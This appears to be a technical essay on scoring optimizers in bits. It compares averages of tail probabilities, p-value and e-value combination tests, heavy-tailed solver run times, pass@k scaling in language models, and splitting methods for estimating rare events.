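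$$v_r(b) = \frac{2^{-rb} - 1}{2^{-r} - 1}$$

| Bits of a run | Value at $r = 1$ | Value near $r = 0$ | Value at $r = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 40 | just under 2 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |

At $r = 1$, all the bits after the first are together worth no more than the first. At $r = -1$, each bit is worth twice as much as the one before. Neither seems right as a general rule. A parachute packer who has beaten half of all random packings still has nearly all the important work left to do, and a molecule twice as rare as the last one found is not usually twice as useful. The neutral value is not automatically right either, since usefulness would grow in proportion to the number of bits only by coincidence.

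So $r$ depends on who is comparing the optimizers. Two people can agree on the ordering, the baseline and every recorded run, and still rank the optimizers differently because one is more averse to failure.

### Why additivity doesn't settle it

We might be able to find the correct $r$ by requiring a property that any measure of optimization should have. The obvious candidate is additivity over independent tasks. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest this in *Optimisation Measures* (2023) but leave it for others to formulate.

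Suppose an optimizer works on two independent tasks, and a joint outcome counts as at least as good only if it is at least as good on each task. The joint tail probability is then $q_1 q_2$. Since the tasks are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[(q_1 q_2)^r] = \mathbb{E}[q_1^r]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2^r]$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $-r$ shows that $S_r$ for the pair is the sum of the two separate scores. This is true for every $r$, so we can't use additivity to choose a value of $r$. If a steady controller and a lucky selector work on unrelated tasks, their joint score is 3.15 bits by the mean tail probability and 7.30 by expected bits, each the sum of the separate scores. The target score is also additive if success means hitting both targets.

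Additivity does rule out many other averages. In *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, Alfréd Rényi considered measures that convert each term with an increasing function $g$, take a weighted average, and convert back. Together with a few weaker conditions, additivity forces $g$ to be either linear or exponential. This is because adding a fixed amount $y$ to every outcome of a gamble must raise the result by exactly $y$. So $g(x+y)$ must give the same averages as $g(x)$, which is possible only if one is a linear function of the other, and only linear and exponential functions have this property for every $y$. The linear case gives Shannon's measure. For the bits of a run, the linear case gives expected bits, and the exponential cases give the rest of the $S_r$ family. Aczél proved a matching result for codewords whose lengths are whole numbers.

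Averaging the square root of the bits, for example, fails the test. The median, which involves no converting or averaging, also fails. Suppose a process scores 10 bits in 40% of its runs and 0 in the rest, so its median is 0. Over two independent tasks, it scores at least 10 bits in total 64% of the time, so the median total is 10, although the two medians add up to 0.

More scores are possible if we drop the requirement of a single function $g$. Mu and colleagues require only that a score equal the number of bits when a process always produces the same number, add up over independent processes, and never fall when a process becomes more likely to reach every level. They prove that, when the bits are bounded, the scores that meet these conditions are exactly the weighted averages of the $S_r$ family, including its two extremes. For example, half the expected bits plus half the mean tail probability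 score is still additive, and it gives the lucky selector 3.2 bits.

*Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) replaces the last of those conditions with aversion to spread, which means that making a gamble more variable without changing its average must never improve it. This also allows scores that subtract a fixed multiple of the variance from the mean, which is the small-spread formula used as a definition. With the multiple of 0.35 from the Jensen gap, the lucky selector scores about −42 bits. That is lower than the score of a process that always ends in the worst possible state, which is zero, even though no run of the selector ends in a worse state.

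Requiring the score to be finite for heavy-tailed optimizers rules out negative values of $r$, but leaves expected bits, the mean tail probability and everything between them. The same requirement is more restrictive for gambles. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier result by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz about gambles with thicker tails, whose means, variances and higher moments are still finite. Only the ordinary average meets the conditions and is finite for all of these gambles, because every other member of the family is infinite for at least one. But those gambles can have thick tails in both directions, and the bits of a run never go below zero. When $r$ is positive, $q^r$ always lies between 0 and 1, and $S_r$ is finite for any process that scores a finite number of bits in each run.

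## What the statistics of combining p-values shows

Additivity does not determine which of these averages to use, but it may be easier to answer the narrower question of how strongly a record of runs indicates that anything was optimizing at all. The tail probability of a run is a p-value for the hypothesis that no optimizer was present, and statisticians have been combining p-values since the 1930s.

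Under that hypothesis, each run is a draw from the baseline. A p-value is any statistic that is at most $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, for every $\alpha$. For $q$, this probability is exactly $\alpha$ when outcomes are continuous, and ties can only lower it. With eight equally likely states, for example, $q$ is at most 0.2 only if the run ends in the best state, which has probability 0.125. More generally, Ramdas and Wang (2025) state in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that for any quantity with a known distribution under the hypothesis, the tail probability of the observed value is a p-value.

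To combine several p-values, a statistician ranks whole series of runs by a single number and calculates how often a random series would rank at least as high. This tail probability is the combined p-value. Fisher's test ranks series by their total bits. If two runs have $q = 1/8$ and $q = 1/2$, the total is 4 bits and the product of the tail probabilities is 1/16. Two random draws have a product of 1/16 or less with probability $\tfrac{1}{16}(1 + \ln 16) \approx 0.24$, so the series as a whole scores only 2.1 bits. This is 1.9 bits less than the total because many other pairs, such as 1/4 and 1/4, have the same total.

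Each of the scores for repeated runs has a matching test:

| Test | Ranks a series of $K$ runs by | Matching score | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher (1932) | sum of $-\ln q$ | expected bits | chi-squared tail, $2K$ degrees of freedom |
| Edgington (1972) | sum of $q$ | mean tail probability | chance that $K$ uniform numbers have so small a sum |
| Harmonic mean | mean of $1/q$ | mean reciprocal | roughly $1/\text{mean}(1/q)$ when that is small |
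| Tippett (1931) | smallest $q$ | best run | $1 - (1 - q_{\min})^K$ |
| Wilkinson (1951) | largest $q$ | worst run | $q_{\max}^K$ |

A score and its test put series of the same length in the same order, but they measure different things. The steady controller scores 2 bits whether it has run ten times or a thousand, while most of its combined p-values keep shrinking as evidence accumulates.

The tests can disagree widely on real data. *A comparison of combined p-value functions for meta-analysis* (Held, Hofmann and Pawel, 2024) applies them to seven randomized trials of corticosteroids for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. One large trial found clearly fewer deaths with the drugs, while two very small ones gave weak evidence of more deaths. For the hypothesis of no effect, Tippett's test gives a p-value of 0.002 and Fisher's gives 0.003, but Edgington's gives 0.18 and Wilkinson's 0.77.

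Held and colleagues prefer Edgington's test, partly because it treats an ordering and its reverse alike. Reversing the ordering changes each $q$ to $1 - q$ and Edgington's p-value to one minus itself. Fisher's test lacks this symmetry. The earlier process that ends half its runs at $q = 1/1024$ and the other half in disaster counts as a strong optimizer under Fisher's test, and it would still count as one if disaster were the goal. Under Edgington's test, the good and bad runs nearly cancel.

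### Which optimizer each test detects best

In 1954 Allan Birnbaum showed that every reasonable way of combining independent p-values is the best way to detect some departure from chance, where "reasonable" means that lowering a p-value never weakens the combined evidence. All the tests in the table meet this condition, so Birnbaum's result doesn't rule any of them out. We can still ask which optimizer each test is best at detecting. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) works out several answers using the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, the most powerful test against a specific alternative ranks results by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under chance.

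Fisher's test is the most powerful when $q$ follows a Beta($a$, 1) distribution, which has density $a q^{a-1}$ with $a$ below 1. Waiting times provide an example. Suppose light bulbs have exponentially distributed lifetimes, and an engineer makes them last longer on average without changing the shape of the distribution. The bits of a bulb are then proportional to its lifetime, so adding up bits means adding up hours of light. For $K$ runs, the log likelihood ratio is

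$$K \ln a + (1-a)\sum_{i=1}^{K} (-\ln q_i)$$

The likelihood depends on the runs only through the sum of the logarithms of their p-values. The average score in bits therefore contains all the information the runs provide about $a$, and the same average in nats is the best estimate of $1/a$.

Now suppose the outcomes are repair times, where shorter is better. If $n$ equally good mechanics race on every job and only the fastest time counts, each run is the best of $n$ draws. Its $q$ follows Beta(1, $n$), and the log likelihood ratio becomes

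$$K \ln n - (n-1)\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(-\ln(1 - q_i)\big)$$

The most powerful test here, which Karl Pearson proposed in 1933, uses the sum of $-\ln(1-q)$. The best estimate of $n$ is one divided by the mean of $-\ln(1-q)$. Since $-\ln(1-q)$ is close to $q$ when $q$ is small, this is nearly one divided by the mean tail probability. For three runs with $q$ of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the estimate is 49.4, and one divided by the mean tail probability is 50.

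Using the wrong average increases the number of runs needed for a given precision. For a best-of-$n$ selector with large $n$, estimating $n$ from the average bits takes about 1.6 times as many runs as estimating it from the mean of $q$. But if $q$ follows Beta($a$, 1) and the process averages 13.2 bits, estimating $a$ from the mean of $q$ takes more than five times as many runs as estimating it from the average bits.

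That process has the highest expected bits for its KL. A similar result holds for Edgington's test. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show that it is the most powerful test when the density of $q$ is proportional to $e^{-bq}$, which is the behaviour Gui and colleagues found to have the highest win rate for a given KL. In both cases, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of the quantity being averaged, so the average is the most powerful test for detecting the behaviour that raises it most for a given KL.

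The lucky selector's runs are a mixture of random draws and hits on one rare target, which fits neither family. Its likelihood ratio therefore depends only on how many runs hit the target. The most powerful test counts successes on a target fixed in advance, as the success probability does.

Under the most powerful test for the steady controller, a run at exactly $q = 1/4$ would be evidence for the controller and a *better* run would be evidence against it. Birnbaum's condition excludes such a test. Of the tests that satisfy the condition, Wilkinson's gives the strongest evidence for the controller. If twenty runs at $q = 1/4$ count as evidence under one of these tests, twenty better runs must count as at least equally strong evidence. Random draws reach $q = 1/4$ or better in all twenty runs with probability $(1/4)^{20}$, so none of these tests can give a smaller p-value, and Wilkinson's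 gives exactly this one.

Of the ways to combine runs, using only the best one has the weakest case behind it. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy find that this method, Tippett's test, is most powerful when one result is surprisingly good and the others are random draws that must be worse. The runs would then depend on one another in an odd way, and both researchers consider the test very difficult to justify in practice.

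They also simulated combinations of 2 to 100 tests, drawing 100,000 samples for each number. When the alternative made a positive test statistic larger than chance would, as with the light bulbs, Fisher's test did best and Pearson's was far behind. When the alternative made the statistic smaller, Pearson's did best, Fisher's did poorly and Tippett's had almost no power to detect the alternative. Edgington's test performed about equally well in both cases, so it is a fairly safe choice for someone who doesn't know which kind of optimizer to expect.

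### Twenty runs

Suppose the steady controller and the lucky selector each run 20 times. The controller has $q = 1/4$ every time. The selector hits twice, with $q = 2^{-40}$, and its 18 misses are exactly as good as random draws are on average, with a mean $q$ of 1/2 and a mean score of 1 nat. For the steady controller:

1. Fisher's statistic is twice the sum of $-\ln q$, which is $2 \times 20 \times 1.386 = 55.5$. Chance exceeds this with probability 0.053.
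2. Edgington's statistic is the sum of $q$, which is 5. Twenty random draws would have a sum of 10 on average, and a sum of 5 or less has probability $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

For the lucky selector:

1. Fisher's statistic is $2 \times (2 \times 27.7 + 18) = 146.9$, with probability $4 \times 10^{-14}$.
2. Edgington's statistic is 9, because the hits add almost nothing to the 18 misses. Chance does at least that well 22% of the time.

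By the usual 5% standard, Fisher's test just fails to detect the steady controller, and Edgington's test doesn't come close to detecting the lucky selector. The other tests extend the pattern:

| Test | Steady controller | Lucky selector |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson (worst run) | $9 \times 10^{-13}$ | about 0.5 |
| Pearson | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.35 |
| Edgington | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.22 |
| Fisher | 0.053 | $4 \times 10^{-14}$ |
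| Harmonic mean | above 0.5 | $9 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Tippett (best run) | 0.997 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |

(The selector's figure for the worst run assumes that its worst miss has $q = 0.96$, which is typical of 18 random draws.)

For the lucky selector, Fisher's test gives a smaller p-value than the two tests that concentrate on the best runs. It combines the evidence from both hits, whereas Tippett's test would give the same result for one hit. But the misses still weaken its result a lot. Someone who had named the rare target in advance and counted the hits would get a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

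More runs help some tests much more than others. In a long series, the base-2 logarithm of a combined p-value falls by a nearly constant amount per run:

| Test | Steady controller | Lucky selector |
|---|---|---|
| Edgington | 0.59 bits per run | 0.02 bits per run |
| Fisher | 0.09 bits per run | 1.98 bits per run |

By Fisher's test, each run of a process that averages $m$ nats adds $m - 1 - \ln m$ nats of evidence, the same as the minimum KL in the cap on expected bits. By Edgington's test, about 90 typical runs of the lucky selector would be needed to reach a p-value of 0.05. Tippett's test and the harmonic mean would never detect the steady controller. As the series gets longer, the best of many random draws keeps improving and so does their mean reciprocal, but the controller stays at 1/4, so it looks worse by both tests.

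Fisher's test is also weak when hits are rare and only moderately impressive. If one of 20 runs reaches $q = 1/1000$ and the other 19 are average random draws, Fisher's p-value is 0.10 and Tippett's is 0.02. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) describes the same weakness in meta-analysis, for instance when only two of ten studies found a real effect. The usual fix is to add the logarithms of only the smallest p-values, choose how many to include based on the data, and correct for that choice.

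But Fisher's test has a strong advantage when each p-value summarizes a lot of data. Suppose five laboratories each run an optimizer many times and report one p-value. As the number of runs at each laboratory grows, no method of combining the five p-values gives a result that shrinks at a faster rate than Fisher's. Littell and Folks proved this in 1973, and Fang and colleagues extend it to cases where some laboratories find nothing. Taking only the smallest p-value is less efficient because it ignores the evidence from the other four laboratories.

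### Runs that depend on one another

All of these p-values assume independent runs. Runs can depend on one another if they share a random seed, a starting position or an opponent. If all 20 runs of the steady controller were copies of a single run, the probability of matching the whole record by chance would be one in four.

Vovk and Wang calculated how much each average needs to increase to remain a valid p-value under *any* dependence. The arithmetic mean of $K$ p-values needs a factor of 2, the geometric mean a factor of $e$, the harmonic mean at most $e \ln K$, and the smallest p-value $K$. The largest p-value needs no correction. On the bit scale, multiplying by a factor means subtracting its logarithm:

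| Score | Bits to subtract | For $K = 20$ | Left for steady controller | Left for lucky selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst run | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Mean $q$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Expected bits | $\log_2 e$ | 1.44 | 0.56 | 3.86 |
| Mean $1/q$ | $\log_2(e \ln K)$ | 3.0 | none | 33.7 |
| Best run | $\log_2 K$ | 4.3 | none | 35.7 |

(The harmonic correction is slightly too cautious. The exact figure for 20 runs is 2.5 bits.)

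An example with two runs shows where the factor of 2 comes from. Suppose that with probability $\alpha$ both runs land in the best $\alpha$ of outcomes, and that whenever they do, their tail probabilities add up to $\alpha$. Each run on its own can still have the same distribution as a random draw. But the mean of the two tail probabilities is $\alpha/2$ with probability $\alpha$, so we must double it to get a valid p-value.

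The corrections of 1 bit and 1.44 bits are also the scores that random draws get by the mean tail probability and by expected bits. The same is true of every $S_r$ with $r$ above $-1$. Vovk and Wang find a factor of $(1+r)^{1/r}$, whose base-2 logarithm is exactly the score of a random process. This gives a second reason to subtract the chance score, because we can treat the remaining bits as evidence even if we know nothing about how the runs are related.

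Not knowing how the runs depend on each other most weakens the tests that gain most from repetition. Fisher's test gave the lucky selector about 44 bits of evidence when its runs were independent, and the corrected average leaves fewer than 4. The test based on the best run loses almost nothing, because its evidence came from a single run to begin with. In practice, people often know something about the dependence and can do better. *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that Fisher's test usually requires either the joint distribution of the p-values under chance or a lot of resampling. For an optimizer, resampling could mean drawing whole series of runs from the baseline, with the same shared seeds or opponents, and counting how often they match the optimizer's record.

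The harmonic mean of the p-values needs a correction even when the runs are independent. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that without one it rejects too often at every significance level, and that no fixed multiplier corrects this for every number of runs. But the correction is small when the evidence is strong. For ten p-values, *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, 2019) lowers the 0.05 threshold to 0.040 and the 0.001 threshold to 0.00099.

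Wilson recommends the harmonic mean over Fisher's test when the p-values may be positively correlated, or when they belong to rival explanations, only one of which can be true. In some standard tests, $1/p$ equals the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting version of an explanation, so averaging $1/p$, as the harmonic mean does, averages the support for the rival explanations. In a genetic study of neuroticism with 6.5 million variants, using the harmonic mean revealed regions of chromosome 12 that were significant even though no single variant in them was.

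If the optimizer is real, it was at work in every run, which is a reason to multiply the evidence from the runs instead of averaging it. The mean reciprocal seems better suited to the case where someone sees one run and doesn't know the optimizer's goal. They could score that run under 20 possible goals and average $1/q$ over the goals.

### Tail probabilities and likelihood ratios

The commenter under Yudkowsky's post who wanted likelihood ratios instead of tail probabilities would object to all of these tests. But the commenter conceded that tail probabilities seem to work if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits.

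That is nearly right. Suppose an optimizer's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 bits. With continuous outcomes, the likelihood ratio for a run that scores $b$ bits is $2^b / (1000 \ln 2)$, so the run provides $b - 9.4$ bits of evidence. Each extra bit of optimization adds one bit of evidence, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but the total is 9.4 bits lower because we don't know how strong the optimizer is. A 40-bit run still provides 30.6 bits of evidence, while a 2-bit run is evidence against an optimizer of this kind.

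*E-values* let one use likelihood ratios while keeping the guarantees of a statistical test. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Ramdas and Wang explain it as a bet. A sceptic who doubts that only chance is at work pays one dollar before a run and receives the e-value in dollars afterwards. If the runs really are random draws, the sceptic can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%.

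The reciprocal $1/q$ is not an e-value, because its average under chance is infinite. In betting terms, a fair ticket on a target of baseline probability $t$ pays $1/t$ if the run hits the target. Someone who could choose the ticket after the run would choose $t = q$ and collect $1/q$. The bits of a run are therefore the logarithm of the payoff from the best bet in hindsight. The bet is fair if the target is fixed before the run.

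There are many valid ways to convert $q$ into an e-value. One is $\kappa q^{\kappa - 1}$, where $\kappa$ is any number between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 1/2$, a run gives half its bits, minus one, as evidence, so a 40-bit hit gives 19 bits and a 2-bit run gives none. This e-value is the likelihood ratio for Beta(1/2, 1), one of the alternatives for which Fisher's test is the most powerful. If the alternative is a best-of-$n$ selector, the e-value is $n(1-q)^{n-1}$. When the hypothesis is a single distribution, such as the baseline, Ramdas and Wang show that every e-value that can't be improved is a likelihood ratio for *some* alternative.

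So the commenter's main point holds for e-values. The sceptic has to say what kind of optimizer to expect, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether that expectation is right. But even if it is wrong, the guaranteed limit on the probability of being fooled by chance still holds.

In the 20-run example, suppose the sceptic reinvests all the winnings after each run. A bet on a best-of-4 selector turns one dollar into about $35,000 on the steady controller and leaves less than a billionth of a cent on the lucky selector. The bet with $\kappa = 1/2$ returns exactly one dollar on the controller and about $8.5 billion on the selector. Someone who doesn't know which process to expect can put half a dollar on each strategy. The average of two e-values is also an e-value, and this hedge always ends with at least half as much money as the better strategy, which is a difference of at most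 one bit.

Reinvestment is valid even if the sceptic decides whether to continue after looking at the results so far. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, which is a serious weakness if people tend to keep running an optimizer only when it looks promising.

The bets still don't measure optimization. The best average growth a bettor can achieve, in bits per run, is the KL divergence of the process from the baseline, whether the behaviour is good or bad. A bettor who predicted that a process would always end in the worst of a trillion equally likely states would gain about 40 bits per run, though the process scores zero for optimization.

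## What repeated runs of real optimizers look like

The averages differ only when an optimizer's runs vary a lot. Some real optimizers vary enormously even on the same task, and measuring how much can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

### Heavy tails in running times

*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) studied solvers that build up a solution one choice at a time and backtrack when they get stuck. The researchers made these solvers choose at random between options that looked about equally good, so each random seed gave a different run. In one experiment, a solver had to complete an 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, with 30% of the cells already filled. Over 10,000 runs on the same grid, half finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% still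 had no solution after 100,000 backtracks. The median quickly settled at 1, but the mean kept changing as more runs were added, because an occasional very long run was enough to shift it.

The probability of needing more than $x$ backtracks fell roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, a distribution with this tail has an infinite mean, as $1/q$ does for random draws. Gomes and colleagues' estimates of $\alpha$ for eight combinations of solver and problem ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. The true means are finite because a backtracking search must eventually finish, but the limit on its length is so large that runs rarely come near it. They tentatively suggest that this happens because a few critical choices largely determine the rest of the solution. A solver that gets these right early finishes almost at once, but one bad early choice can commit it to searching an enormous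 region with no solutions.

Heavy tails aren't universal. Two backtracking solvers had them on a logistics problem, but Walksat, which makes small changes to a complete trial solution, did not. Problems with no solution didn't produce them either.

These experiments measured run times rather than bits. Every finished run solves the problem, so an ordering of outcomes that ignores time gives all finished runs the same score. When runs have a deadline, the spread in run times affects the scores because some runs end without a solution.

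With a budget of 300 backtracks on a 20-by-20 grid, one solver failed about 70% of the time. When it restarted after every 4 backtracks, it failed about 0.01% of the time. The budget allows 75 of these short runs, and a success rate of about 12% per run is enough to produce that result. This rate is close to the lucky selector's hit rate.

Suppose a solution is worth 40 bits and an unfinished run counts as the worst outcome. Restarts then raise the expected bits from 12 to almost 40, and the score for the mean tail probability from 0.5 bits to 13.3. On the latter score, the solver is below the steady controller without restarts and well above it with them. A poor score of this kind may therefore be due to how someone used the budget rather than to the solver.

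*Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help for practically every long-tailed distribution of running times. According to *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), most leading solvers for logical satisfiability problems now use restarts. But the interval between restarts has to be about right. The logistics problem took an average of about 1,900 backtracks with a restart every 16 backtracks, about 148,000 with a restart every 4, and about 308,000 with a restart every 128,000.

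### How many runs are enough?

Noori, Valiante and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers*, treat each run of a fixed length as a success or a failure. From the success probability $s$ they calculate how many runs give a 99% chance of at least one success:

$$R_{99} = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-s)}$$

For the lucky selector, with $s = 0.1$, $R_{99}$ is 44 runs. Multiplying $R_{99}$ by the time each run takes gives the *time to solution*, a common measure for comparing optimizers. Neither figure uses a baseline, so both measure how quickly an optimizer reaches its target, not how hard the target is to reach by chance.

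To know $s$ to within 0.03 with 95% confidence takes 1,064 runs in the worst case, and to know it to within 0.01 takes about 9,600. But an error of 0.03 is trivial when $s$ is 0.5 and serious when $s$ is 0.05. To get $R_{99}$ right to within 10%, Noori and colleagues derive a requirement of roughly

$$n \approx 465\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

This gives about 4,200 runs for the lucky selector. For optimizers that usually succeed, the formula gives too few runs, so the researchers add a correction. In their simulations, the number of runs needed ranged from a few hundred at $s = 0.9$ to about 5,000 at $s = 0.1$. Since nobody knows $s$ beforehand, they recommend starting with a small number of runs, such as 100, estimating $s$, and using the formula to decide how many more to do. The experimenter then repeats the calculation with all the runs so far until there are enough.

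They also ran a version of Walksat on 30 problems, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 repeats. Estimates from 100 repeats were up to 60% lower or 40% higher than those from 10,000. In one case, one solver setting looked about 11% better than the other after 100 repeats, but worse by about the same margin after 10,000.

Errors of this size matter less on a bit scale. When successes are rare, an $R_{99}$ that is 60% too low corresponds to an estimate of $s$ that is about 2.5 times too high, which adds only 1.3 bits to $\log_2(s/t)$. For a target that is 40 bits hard, 100 runs may therefore be plenty.

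Expected bits are harder to estimate, because each hit has such a large effect on the average. A ten-run test of the lucky selector can turn out in very different ways:

| Hits in ten runs | Probability | Typical average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.4 bits |
| 1 | 39% | 5.3 bits |
| 2 | 19% | 9.2 bits |
| 3 or more | 7% | 13 bits or more |

More than a third of these tests contain no hits, and in about three out of ten tests the selector's average falls below the steady controller's 2 bits. The bits of a single run have a standard deviation of about 11.7, so the average over $n$ runs has a standard error of $11.7/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the standard error to one bit takes about 136 runs, and half a bit takes about 540.

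The mean tail probability needs far fewer runs here. Ten are enough to estimate the selector's score of 1.15 bits with a standard error of about 0.3.

The advantage reverses for an optimizer that rarely fails. Suppose a process scores 20 bits in 999 runs out of 1,000 and ends in the worst possible state in the other. About 90% of the time, a hundred runs will contain no failure. In that case, the estimate of expected bits will be only 0.02 bits too high, but the score for the mean tail probability will be 20 bits instead of about 10. The number of runs needed depends on whether rare successes or rare failures dominate the chosen average, and someone who has seen neither may not know which to expect.

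### Many problems, many attempts

Researchers often run an optimizer on many problems instead of repeatedly on one, so the results also vary because the problems differ. *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?* recounts that people took the heavy tails of search algorithms as a sign that many problems are exceptionally hard, until experiments showed such tails across runs on a single typical problem. For language models, differences between problems are very important.

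Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, started from a puzzle in earlier data. The data came from language models that had made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, where one correct answer was enough to count a problem as solved. As the number of attempts $k$ increased, minus the logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, roughly $k^{-b}$. That is surprisingly slow, as the following steps show:

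1. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially.
2. The success rate after $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Once this is close to 1, minus its logarithm is approximately $(1-p)^k$, so it falls exponentially too. The data confirmed this for the individual problems.
3. To get the average failure rate, integrate $(1-p)^k$ over the distribution of $p$ among the problems. After many attempts, most of what remains comes from problems with $p$ below roughly $1/k$.
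4. If the density of $p$ near zero is approximately $C p^{b-1}$, the integral is approximately $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is a power law.

For example, if $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is $1/(k+1)$. (The same integral gives the mean tail probability of a best-of-$n$ selector.) After 99 attempts, 1% of the problems remain unsolved on average, although a problem with $p = 1/2$ would almost certainly have been solved.

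The power law therefore comes from averaging over problems. On any single problem, the failure rate still falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law can arise only if success rates cluster near zero in this way. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the contrasting case, in which so few problems have success rates near zero that the average failure rate falls faster than any power law.

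A process that succeeds in 10% of attempts might have a 10% chance on every problem, or it might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest. The overall success rate can't distinguish these cases, and neither can one attempt at each of a million problems. Two attempts per problem are enough, because the first process succeeds twice on 1% of the problems and the second on 10%. With 29 attempts per problem, the first process solves about 95% of them and the second still solves 10%.

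Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that results from $n$ attempts per problem determine the average success rate for up to $n$ attempts, but usually not for more, however many problems there are. They applied this to public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, in which the language model Llama-3-70B still fails on about 3.1% of a set of mathematics problems after 1,000 attempts. Data from only 16 attempts per problem would have placed that figure somewhere between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range shrinks to between 3.08% and 3.19%. Forecasts beyond $n$ attempts can still be useful, but they depend on an assumed shape for the distribution of success rates.

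The same spread affects how many attempts it takes to solve a problem. If someone keeps trying each problem until the model solves it, the average number of attempts is the mean of $1/p$, which is infinite when $b$ is below 1. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, recommend moving to another problem after every failure. With an unlimited supply of problems, the average number of attempts per solved problem is then $1/\mathbb{E}[p]$. If half the problems have $p = 1/2$ and half have $p = 1/1000$, the average falls from 501 attempts to about 4. This reduction is another case of Jensen's inequality. It comes from solving mostly easy problems, so with a finite supply the hard ones are left until the end.

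### Estimating a very small q

Expected bits also depend on the exact $q$ of each hit. Sometimes counting gives it, as with the combinations of a safe, but usually someone has to estimate it by drawing from the baseline. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that $n$ draws almost never contain an event whose probability is far below $1/n$, so they can't distinguish $10^{-10}$ (33 bits) from $10^{-20}$ (66 bits).

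Even so, a failed search puts an upper limit on $q$. If none of a million baseline draws is as good as the lucky selector's hits, then with 95% confidence their $q$ is below about three in a million, so each hit scores at least 18.3 bits. Scoring each hit at 18.3 bits instead of 40 lowers the expected bits from 5.3 to 3.1, which is still higher than the steady controller's. The mean tail probability hardly changes. The score for hitting the rare target falls most, from 36.7 bits to 15.

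*Multilevel splitting* can measure much smaller probabilities by approaching the rare outcome in stages. In the version that Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, describes, one climb works as follows:

1. Draw an outcome from the baseline.
2. Draw again from the baseline, but only from outcomes better than the last one.
3. Repeat until a draw is at least as good as the outcome of interest, and count the draws that fell short.

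Draws add 1.44 bits each on average, the same as the chance score, because each is a random draw from the outcomes that remain. An outcome worth 40 bits takes about 28 draws to pass, compared with about a trillion for plain sampling. The average count over several climbs estimates $-\ln q$. With 58 climbs, or about 1,700 draws, the standard error is one bit. For a fixed number of climbs, the error grows only with the square root of the bits, so an 80-bit outcome is not much harder to measure than a 40-bit one.

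The average count gives an unbiased estimate of the bits but not of $q$. Walter adjusts the formula to make the estimate of $q$ unbiased. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that a more general method also gives an unbiased estimate of $q$ if the draws in step 2 are exact. Because of Jensen's inequality, converting an unbiased estimate of $q$ to bits overestimates them on average, by about a third of a bit with 58 climbs.

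Step 2 is difficult because people can rarely draw directly from the better outcomes. Instead, they take an outcome that is already good enough, change it slightly at random many times, and reject any change that makes it too poor. Walter's examples use 20 such changes per draw, which would bring the total for the 40-bit outcome to about 33,000, still far less than a trillion. The method also needs partial successes. If every wrong combination leaves a safe equally shut, there are no intermediate levels, and splitting is no better than guessing combinations at random.

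Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to small language models. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction, for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. For the rarest tokens, methods that searched through input texts often found no suitable text and estimated zero. Parulekar and Liu instead searched the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes from a text, which can change in small steps. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did better than the strongest rival on models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. But the method needs a formula for the baseline distribution of the activations, which they had to fit to data. If the fit is poor, the estimates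 are biased, and extra draws don't remove the bias because they come from the wrong baseline.
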